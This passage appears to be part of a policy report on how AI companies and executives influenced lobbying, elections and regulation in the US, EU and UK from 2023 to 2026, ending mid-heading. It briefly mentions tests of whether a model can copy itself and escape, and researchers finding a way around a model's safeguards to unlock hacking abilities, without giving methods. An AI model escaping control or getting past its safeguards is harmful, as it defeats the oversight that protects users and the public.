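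| Company | Federal lobbying, $ million | Bills lobbied on in 2024 | Of these, with an AI term in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 90.9 | 43 | 11 |
| Amazon | 84.5 | 108 | 7 |
| Google | 58.2 | 103 | 22 |
| Microsoft | 44.2 | 126 | 30 |
| Palantir | 17.3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2.6 | 9 | 9 |
| Nvidia | 2.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic | 1.4 | 4 | 4 |

The large totals mostly reflect large companies with many concerns, such as privacy, competition and taxes. Searching bill titles for AI is also a crude way to find AI lobbying. It would miss the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 as part of a budget bill.

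Nvidia spent less on federal lobbying in more than five years than Meta typically spends in two or three months. Ranking the companies' influence by lobbying spending would have put Nvidia near the bottom, even though Huang can get the president on the phone.

### Election money

The newer AI companies and their executives have put far more money into elections than into lobbying. Most of the election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

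Leading the Future, a network that wants light federal rules in place of state ones, began in August 2025. Its main donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI with his wife, Anna. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that the network said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, while its main committee's filing showed $50.3 million raised directly. The Brockmans gave $25 million to the network and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives*. Early reports had wrongly put Greg Brockman's contribution to the network at $50 million.

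Public First Action and its affiliated super PACs support candidates who want stricter oversight. The group had raised $80 million by September 2026, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic's contribution is nearly 30 times what it had spent on federal lobbying up to August 2025. Meta set up its own super PAC, the American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state AI regulation, according to Gold (2025) in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

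NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts spending over the whole campaign at more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Musk alone spent more than $445 million. The accounts are less transparent than they look, because Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to an Intercept analysis summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke the disclosure rules.

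### The New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. The version the legislature passed required companies with more than $100 million in revenue to publish security protocols and report serious safety incidents. It also required them to make sure their models created no unreasonable risk of mass casualties or losses above $1 billion.

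Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores claimed that the law would "crush innovation" and cost New York jobs. It also tied him to groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, a link that Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found to be inaccurate. According to NDTV Profit, the network spent $8 million to defeat Bores and Public First spent $15 million to help him. He lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher in June.

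The side with nearly twice as much AI money lost, yet many people took the result as proof of what AI money can do. Attacks may work better than praise, or Democrats in Manhattan may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Without polls from before and after the advertisements, nobody can say how many votes either network changed.

The victory also created problems for the winners. It mobilised AI safety advocates, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman in October that he would not give again. Bores thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

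### The November midterms

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates in November, and 41 won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First won 10 of 17. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. The Intercept calculated that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

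Leading the Future often lost when it took risks. Its Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that it also spent more than $500,000 on Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who both lost. Several Republicans backed by Public First lost too. Public First's most valuable winners were probably Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most sweeping state AI laws and will now sit in the House.

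A Democratic wave explains much of this. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) describes Democrats winning in Texas and Ohio after campaigning against data centres. Musk spent $224 million in Texas, but almost every Republican running statewide lost. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

The advertisements make it even harder to read the results as a verdict on AI policy, because some gave voters reasons to support a candidate that had nothing to do with AI. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One, from Leading the Future's Democratic arm, praised Ben McAdams of Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, as a "MAGA warrior".

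The winners did not always adopt their backers' views. McAdams has since called for federal guardrails. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship, and he endorsed state AI regulation that the network's donors oppose.

Leading the Future may not need to win over many legislators, though. A federal AI law has to pass both houses, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto, so a group needs far fewer allies to stop one than to pass one. The network may also deter legislators from proposing such laws. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said it meant to "intimidate" them out of taking up AI safety, in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear the voters more than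 the money, according to the syndicated report that NDTV Profit carried. Election filings can't show which of them is right, because they don't record a legislator's decision not to sponsor a bill.

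## Policy decisions from 2023 to 2025 in Washington, California, Brussels and London

Lobbying reports and election filings show who tried to influence officials. Researchers can use process tracing, the reconstruction that Carpenter and Moss's standard calls for, to learn whether anyone succeeded. They list the possible explanations for a decision, work out what traces each would have left, and look for those traces. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) uses the term "diagnostic evidence" for evidence that helps researchers choose between rival explanations.

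Collier sorts such evidence into four tests. Suppose the hypothesis is that a phone call from Huang led Trump to approve a chip sale:

- Hoop test: the call must have come before the decision. If it came afterwards, the hypothesis is wrong, but the right order proves little.
- Smoking-gun test: an aide's memo says that the president changed his mind because of the call. Finding the memo nearly settles the matter, but its absence means little, because few aides write such things down.
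- Straw-in-the-wind test: Trump praised Huang that week. This makes the hypothesis slightly more likely and no more.
- Doubly decisive test: a full record of Trump's deliberations confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. Researchers rarely have anything like it.

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) lists several ways researchers can misjudge lobbyists' influence. When lobbying happens in private, they may mistake a lack of evidence for a lack of influence. Lobbyists tend to exaggerate their success, and officials tend to deny it. A company that seems to have achieved nothing may have prevented a worse outcome, and officials may give a powerful industry what it wants before it asks.

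Six decisions or groups of decisions from 2023 to 2025 are documented well enough for a rough version of this exercise. For each, this section examines what company leaders asked for, what contact they had with officials, what the officials decided, and what else could explain the decision.

### Licences for AI models

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what rules he would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license models above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, such as checking whether a model can copy itself and escape. He told another senator that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers (Tech Policy Press, *Transcript*). *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), the written version submitted in June, was milder and said the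 government "should consider" licensing or registration.

Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024) reports that Altman met dozens of lawmakers, and Senator Blumenthal thanked him and IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, for meeting senators privately. According to the law firm Pillsbury, Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker liked the idea of an agency. But Altman may not have persuaded them, since Graham, not Altman, raised licensing in their exchange, by comparing AI with nuclear power. Montgomery told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary.

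That September, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed meetings called the AI Insight Forums. At the first, he asked the executives, advocates and sceptics whether government should have a role in overseeing AI, and everyone raised a hand. They agreed on little else, according to Fortune (2023). Senators could not question the chief executives directly, which drew criticism in Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023).

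The result, in May 2024, was a "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion for AI innovation outside defence but proposed few specific rules, according to The Hill's *Schumer releases long-awaited AI roadmap*. Congress passed no licensing law. In *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), the directors of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, call the forums a stalling tactic.

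Other companies had been arguing against Altman's licensing idea. *Politico*'s *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta, which Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz joined. After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path". The timing is consistent with the lobbying having influenced him but doesn't prove that it did, and he may have needed little persuading.

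ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reports that lawmakers and lobbyists told the Associated Press the lobbying had worked. Lobbyists have an obvious reason to say so. Senator Chris Coons had pointed to a simpler explanation at the hearing when he noted that Congress had failed to pass a data privacy law even though the industry was asking for one. Congress may therefore have failed to act on AI even without the lobbying.

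By May 2025 Altman had changed his emphasis. He told the Senate he wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

### General-purpose models in the EU's AI Act

OpenAI had meanwhile been asking European officials for lighter obligations. The AI Act mostly regulates uses of AI according to their risk, but some legislators wanted to classify general-purpose models as high-risk regardless of how they were used. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, which *Time* magazine later published, OpenAI argued that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to risky uses. Google and Microsoft also lobbied against the classification. In May 2023 Altman toured European capitals, said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the law, and withdrew the threat within days.

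The European Parliament's June 2023 version of the AI Act dropped the blanket label and gave developers of "foundation models" a separate set of duties. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer, had been lobbying for lighter rules with the help of its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

The final deal, in December 2023, kept binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. All of them must document their models, with some exemptions for open models. If a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, the law presumes that it poses a systemic risk, and its developer must also test it for serious dangers, report incidents and protect it from theft.

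The companies therefore avoided the classification they disliked most but did not get voluntary rules. Before Parliament dropped the classification, OpenAI had asked in its paper for roughly what happened. But legislators had a reason to drop it anyway, because it fitted badly into a law about uses of AI. French officials wanted a national champion in AI and may have agreed with Mistral before it lobbied them.

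The result is close to what earlier research on Brussels would predict. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) found in *Interest group success in the European Union* that business is less successful than citizen groups overall, but can protect its interests when few groups are in conflict or Parliament's role is limited. The AI Act was contentious and Parliament had a full say. The proposal for codes of conduct came from national governments, and Parliament's negotiators resisted it.

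Lobbyists also used the Act as an argument in Washington. Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman, told the Associated Press that they kept saying not to do what the EU had done.

### California's two safety bills

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, divided the companies. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have allowed the state to sue them if their failures caused such harm.

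OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that safety rules of this kind should be federal. Microsoft preferred a national law but did not formally oppose the bill, while Musk supported it, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. In July 2024, Anthropic asked Wiener for changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to penalise companies before any harm had happened. Wiener made several of these changes and publicly credited Anthropic. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

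Wiener's acknowledgement is about the most direct evidence of company influence in these cases. He had a reason to flatter Anthropic, whose support would help the bill, but anyone can check his claim by comparing the company's letter with the amended text.

The evidence about the veto is much weaker. Newsom rejected the bill in September 2024, saying it singled out models by their cost and size, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. Obsolete reports intense pressure from the industry and from prominent Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had urged him to sign. Newsom may have vetoed the bill for the reason he gave, because of pressure from the companies, or because of Pelosi, whom the companies may have influenced.

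Newsom then asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, to propose a different approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report endorsed no bill, but Wiener's next bill, SB 53, adopted several of its ideas. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement, liability provisions and audits.

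Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements, and the law he signed in September 2025 allows something similar for incident reports if equivalent federal rules exist. The law is much weaker than SB 1047, but its opponents had wanted no state law of this kind.

### The ban on state AI laws

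In May 2025 House Republicans passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The ban went further than most companies had asked for in their comments on the AI Action Plan. Google and OpenAI had wanted preemption alongside a national framework, though OpenAI's was to be voluntary. Obsolete recounts that Amazon, which Dinesh counted among the companies asking for preemption, had only complained about a patchwork of state laws. TechNet, a trade association, came closest to the ban by suggesting a moratorium on state laws about frontier models until national standards existed. Anthropic belongs to TechNet, but Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times* as "far too blunt an instrument".

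Accounts of where the ban came from conflict:

- Obsolete traces the idea to a May 2024 article by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank funded partly by Google and Amazon.
- A consultant to the ban's opponents described a coordinated effort by technology companies facing bills in several states.
- A technology lobbyist called it a "fluke" that came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz, while the larger companies feared looking greedy.
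- Jason Van Beek, a lobbyist against the ban, thought preemption first gained ground with a congressional task force in December 2024 and then with the comments on the Action Plan.

These stories could all be partly true, and three of them come from people involved in the fight. There is better evidence that companies supported the ban once it existed. American Edge, a group that Meta has funded, bought advertising for it, and the *Financial Times* reported that a lobbyist was pushing for it on behalf of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that Sacks also backed it, calling it the "correct small government position".

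On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Amodei had opposed it, but so had 40 state attorneys general, a number of Republican governors and more than 140 civil society groups. Many of them cared about states' rights or children's safety and would have objected without him. The margin also exaggerates the opposition. Days earlier, the two sides had been counting Republican votes one by one, and most of the ban's supporters, including its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it only after a compromise collapsed.

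The ban's supporters tried again in December through the annual defence bill, while companies lobbied against rules in New York and California in particular, as Insurance Journal (2025) reports. This attempt also failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* connects to Cruz's failed attempt. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the companies got less than Congress could have given them.

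Investors may have influenced the order more than the heads of frontier AI companies did. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026) cites current and former aides who say that Andreessen Horowitz is regularly the first outsider that senior White House officials call about AI. That shows access, but the firm may not have changed the decision, because Sacks and Trump already favoured preemption. Anthropic kept backing state transparency bills while asking for a federal standard, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington* (2026).

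### Nvidia's chips and China

Huang spent much of 2025 trying to persuade Trump to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. He argued that export controls had failed because they encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Amodei wanted tighter controls because he considered chips one of America's few lasting advantages.

In early April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club. NPR then reported that the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but within a week Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed the restriction. A researcher relying on the NPR report alone could have wrongly credited the dinner with ending the plan.

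Huang had more success later in the year. Nvidia had strongly opposed a Biden-era rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, and in May the administration withdrew it. Huang met Trump in July, and a few days later Nvidia announced that it would get licences to sell the H20 in China. In August Trump said he had asked for 20% of the revenue and Huang had talked him down to 15%. The two met again in early December, and less than a week later Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25%.

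Trump's account is good evidence that Huang helped set the price of the August deal, but not that he caused the reversal in July. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked that decision to trade talks in which America wanted rare-earth minerals from China, and Sacks had been arguing that Chinese developers should depend on American technology. Without Huang, Trump might still have traded chips for minerals, though perhaps later or on other terms. The Chinese government reduced the value of Huang's success by discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20.

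### Copyright in Britain

In December 2024 the British government proposed to let AI developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owners opted out. OpenAI and Google wanted a more permissive rule. OpenAI said an opt-out would be hard to operate and asked for a broad exception to copyright instead.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, dined with Altman twice in the spring of 2025. The government had published the proposal months before, so those dinners cannot explain it. Earlier lobbying may have helped, but ministers also had the EU's existing opt-out rule as a model, and a Conservative government had proposed a wider exception in 2022 and then abandoned it.

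*Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that the consultation drew 11,514 responses, 10,112 of them through an online portal. Of the portal responses, 3% supported the government's opt-out plan and 88% wanted developers to license the work they use. Respondents chose to take part, and many were creators with a direct interest, so the figures are weak evidence of British opinion as a whole, but they did show ministers how well organised the opposition was.

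During 2025 ministers backed away from the opt-out. The House of Lords repeatedly voted to make developers disclose which works they had used, but the government kept that duty out of the data law that Parliament passed in June. The law instead required ministers to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. By the end of 2025 the UK had enacted neither the copyright exception the companies wanted nor the disclosure duty they had resisted.

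### Who won

Company leaders succeeded most clearly where one official could decide alone, as Newsom did with his veto and Trump did with chips and the December order. They did worse when they needed a legislature to pass something. Altman got no licensing law, and the supporters of preemption failed twice in Congress. This may be because one person is easier to persuade than hundreds, or because leaders take their requests to officials who already agree with them.

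In the American cases, company leaders took opposing sides, so some of them were bound to win. Altman lost on licensing, which suited IBM and Meta, and the Senate vote that disappointed Meta pleased Amodei. On chips, Huang gained at Amodei's expense. These results are better evidence of which leaders prevailed than of the industry's power. In Brussels and London, the largest companies mostly wanted the same thing and got part of it at best.

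Six cases are too few for a general rule, and all of them were public fights. Dür warns that case studies tend to favour such conflicts, so they miss decisions that companies shaped without anyone noticing.

| Case | What leaders asked for | Outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US licensing | Altman: licences for powerful models. IBM: no new agency | No licensing law |
| EU AI Act | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft: no blanket high-risk label. Mistral: lighter rules | No blanket label, but binding duties |
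| SB 1047 | OpenAI, Google, Meta: no bill. Anthropic: amendments. Musk: pass it | Amended, then vetoed |
| SB 53 | Anthropic: sign it. OpenAI, Meta: opposed | Signed, narrower than SB 1047 |
| State AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta: preemption. Amodei: no moratorium | Senate removed the ban; Trump's order revived the aim |
| Chips for China | Huang: allow sales. Amodei: tighten controls | H20 restricted, then allowed; H200 sales announced |
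| UK copyright | OpenAI, Google: a broad exception for training | No exception; ministers retreated from the opt-out |

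## Policy decisions in Washington in 2026

President Trump made the main federal decisions about AI in 2026 himself, sometimes within hours of a phone call. Between 2023 and 2025, company leaders had been most successful when one official could decide alone, so they could be expected to do well in 2026, and some did. Their influence is harder to judge, though, because most accounts of who persuaded him come from unnamed officials and executives. The documents he signed are more reliable, but they don't show his reasons.

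### The order Trump dropped in May and signed in June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company would not release it to the public. A senior official called it a "red flashing light" in a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times carried. White House staff spent months negotiating an executive order to increase oversight and consulted a range of executives about it.

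*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft. Most of it was instructions for federal agencies to protect their own computer systems. The part about AI models was voluntary, and a developer could let the government examine a powerful model for up to 90 days before release so that officials and selected outside partners could repair the software flaws the model might exploit. The draft also ruled out any mandatory licence or permit.

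The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington.

In nearly every account, Sacks played the leading part. According to Fortune (2026), he had attended official briefings on the order that week and had indicated that he would not oppose it. He began raising objections the night before the signing, and the next morning he called Trump without telling the staff. He argued that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing regime, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Most of this comes from unnamed people, but they spoke to several news organisations and their stories largely agree. Hindustan Times adds that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, told others that Sacks had changed the president's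 mind. Her account is also second-hand, and she wanted the order, so she may have found it convenient to blame an outsider.

Accounts of Musk's and Zuckerberg's roles conflict. Unnamed people told Semafor that both men helped to persuade the White House, partly by appealing to officials who already wanted AI to develop as fast as possible. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) places their conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. But Musk wrote that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and that he still didn't know what the order contained. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Meta said Zuckerberg's conversation also came afterwards. The timing is what Collier calls a hoop test, because these conversations could have influenced the decision only if they came before it. Outsiders can't tell whether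 they did without phone logs. Both men had reasons to deny involvement, but Musk and Meta, unlike Semafor's sources, spoke on the record.

Trump may have needed little persuading. One of Axios' sources said he "just hates regulation". In public, Trump said that he disliked parts of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. That was Sacks's argument, but also a familiar theme of Trump's. Still, Trump had let his staff schedule a ceremony and invite five companies to it. The call from Sacks is the most likely reason he changed his mind within a day.

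Its effect did not last long. Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent urged Trump to reconsider, again according to unnamed people. On 2 June he signed an order in private. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found two notable differences from the May draft: the 90-day window had shrunk to 30 days, and the commerce secretary had been added to the consultations. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts "nearly identical". Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle over delay but "lost the war". Sacks may not even have been responsible for the shorter window, since Gulf News reports that technology companies had been pushing to cut it to 14 days.

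The White House's signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. It also required them to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to be covered. Participating developers and officials then choose together which trusted partners get a model early.

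Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the May draft but saw drawbacks. A laboratory that took part would release its models later than one that stayed out, and officials could pick winners by deciding who got early access. It was also unclear whether the government's testing unit had enough staff, given that companies had recently released six models in three months. A 30-day window shortens the delay but makes the staffing problem worse. Whether the change served the public or only the industry therefore depends on how much testing officials can do in a month, which the order doesn't settle.

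### Sacks's investments

Sacks made the May call two months after he stepped down as czar. He had been a special government employee, a status for people who serve temporarily and may keep outside work, and his venture firm still has a portfolio worth billions of dollars. Its most awkward holding is a stake in SpaceX, which now owns xAI, so the firm has money in a frontier AI company while Sacks advises the president on how to treat such companies. He has also previously invested in Meta.

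These holdings gave Sacks a reason to oppose regulation, though a rather weak one in May, because the order was voluntary and xAI could have ignored it. He objected to what the order might become, and he had argued for limited government involvement since he entered the White House. In September he said that existing laws on product liability and fraud were largely enough for AI models. People with no money in AI hold the same opinion. Officials looked into his businesses, but Hindustan Times does not report that they found he had acted for profit.

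Kwak's problem of distinguishing an industry's outlook from sincere ideology fully applies to Sacks. A stricter ethics rule would have made him choose between keeping his investments and advising the government, and outsiders wouldn't have to guess at his motives.

### The standards body that stalled

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted something more permanent than a review window. In the summer he proposed an industry-funded standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms.

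Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk did not, and each spoke to Trump separately. They worried about concentrated power and asked who would choose the body's members. Trump did not agree to set it up, which frustrated some of his own officials.

All of this comes from unnamed people in one newspaper's report, so it is less well supported than the account of Sacks's call. As with that call, Trump might have said no anyway. But in June he signed an order he had disliked after senior aides pressed him, so his distaste for regulation does not always decide the matter, which makes that explanation a little less likely. The standards body also had supporters inside the White House, but its three famous opponents could reach the president, and they may well have made the difference.

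The objection from Meta, Nvidia and xAI deserves consideration whatever its motive. Stigler's theory predicts that established firms will use a body of this kind to keep competitors out, and a standards body run by three leading laboratories could do that. But the objecting companies are not the small competitors Stigler had in mind, and they could have asked for seats, or for members with no ties to any company. According to the newspaper's sources, they also told Trump that they preferred the light regulation he had already chosen, so better rules for picking members might not have satisfied them.

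The idea could return under Jay Clayton, who became AI czar in October and used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the brokers' authority.

### The September accord

In September, some AI leaders and lawmakers called for a coordinated slowdown. Trump replied on social media that AI's only guardrail should be a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as WSVN reports. On 29 September he promised never to stifle the technology's growth. Later that day he and the leaders of six companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

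The accord is 308 words long. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quote most of it. Each company commits itself to four layers of checks:

- Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models must not hack into systems.
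- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The companies will also meet to agree on standards and best practices. The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

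Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". NEPM (2026), a public broadcaster in New England, notes that the companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had promised to. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute told the Associated Press that President Biden's voluntary commitments had included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports, which the accord lacks. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the accord was "no substitute for hard law" when companies release new generations of models within weeks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*,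 summed up the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

The accord's text is closer to Huang's and Zuckerberg's views than to Amodei's. It begins by saying that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to what Huang and Zuckerberg had been arguing, and Zuckerberg welcomed the accord as "a significant positive step". Amodei was less enthusiastic, telling reporters that the risks were real and that how to address them was "still under discussion". He got outside audits and a hint of future law, but no limit on how fast companies may develop AI. This resemblance doesn't show that Huang and Zuckerberg shaped the text, because Trump and Sacks already held much the same view. Only earlier drafts could show who proposed the opening line.

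The accord set no dates, but on 3 December members of Trump's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on deadlines, which CNA lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

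Outsiders will be able to check some of this, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, and none of the listed dates is for publishing the auditor's findings. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, warned that internal teams and hired evaluators can both come under pressure from the company that pays them. A developer could meet every deadline and still learn, or disclose, very little about its models.

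### Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon

The government was much less deferential when it had its own reasons to act. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to loosen contract terms that barred their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as the R Street Institute recounts. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation it had never applied to an American company. Anthropic sued, and the case was still ongoing in June.

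Both sides acted in public, so this story doesn't depend on anonymous accounts of a phone call, as the May one does. It also shows how limited a chief executive's influence can be, because Amodei could refuse the Pentagon's terms but couldn't stop it from punishing the refusal. The Pentagon probably also had other companies in mind, since any laboratory negotiating a military contract now knows it might be punished for a similar refusal. How far that has changed their terms is unknown.

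### The order that took two models offline

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. The directive therefore barred every foreign national from the models, including Anthropic's own staff. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had no effective way to verify its users' nationality. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains.

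Amazon researchers triggered the crackdown by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards, a finding Anthropic later confirmed in a statement carried by MLex (2026). Fortune reports a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, before the crackdown, and The Decoder relays a report that five other companies had also raised concerns. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, called a meeting of senior officials, who spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The formal letter arrived at about 5:20 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes, and the model was offline by 10 p.m.

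Accounts of those hours differ. According to Fortune (2026), Sacks wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking says Anthropic began by insisting that "this is not a real issue", while a person close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the matter. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can decline to withdraw a model and dispute how serious a flaw is while still offering to work on it.

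Officials and Anthropic also disagree about whether the flaw justified the order. Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that other companies' models could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read Amazon's report, said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She thought the researchers had asked the model what any defender would ask. Her view deserves weight because she is a named expert who saw the evidence, although Anthropic had asked her to review it.

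The controls lasted 18 days. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Anthropic in a letter on 30 June that it no longer needed a licence. Fable 5 returned gradually, while the government at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

According to Lawfare, the directive was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. R Street, which opposes heavy regulation, said it amounted to the mandatory preclearance that the June order had disclaimed. In May, Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary review might turn into licensing. Three weeks later he defended a government decision about which models a company could offer, calling it a reluctant step. He had also clashed with Anthropic repeatedly and accused it of fear-mongering, but he and a White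 House official denied suggestions that the Pentagon quarrel had prompted the directive.

### Requests that companies found hard to refuse

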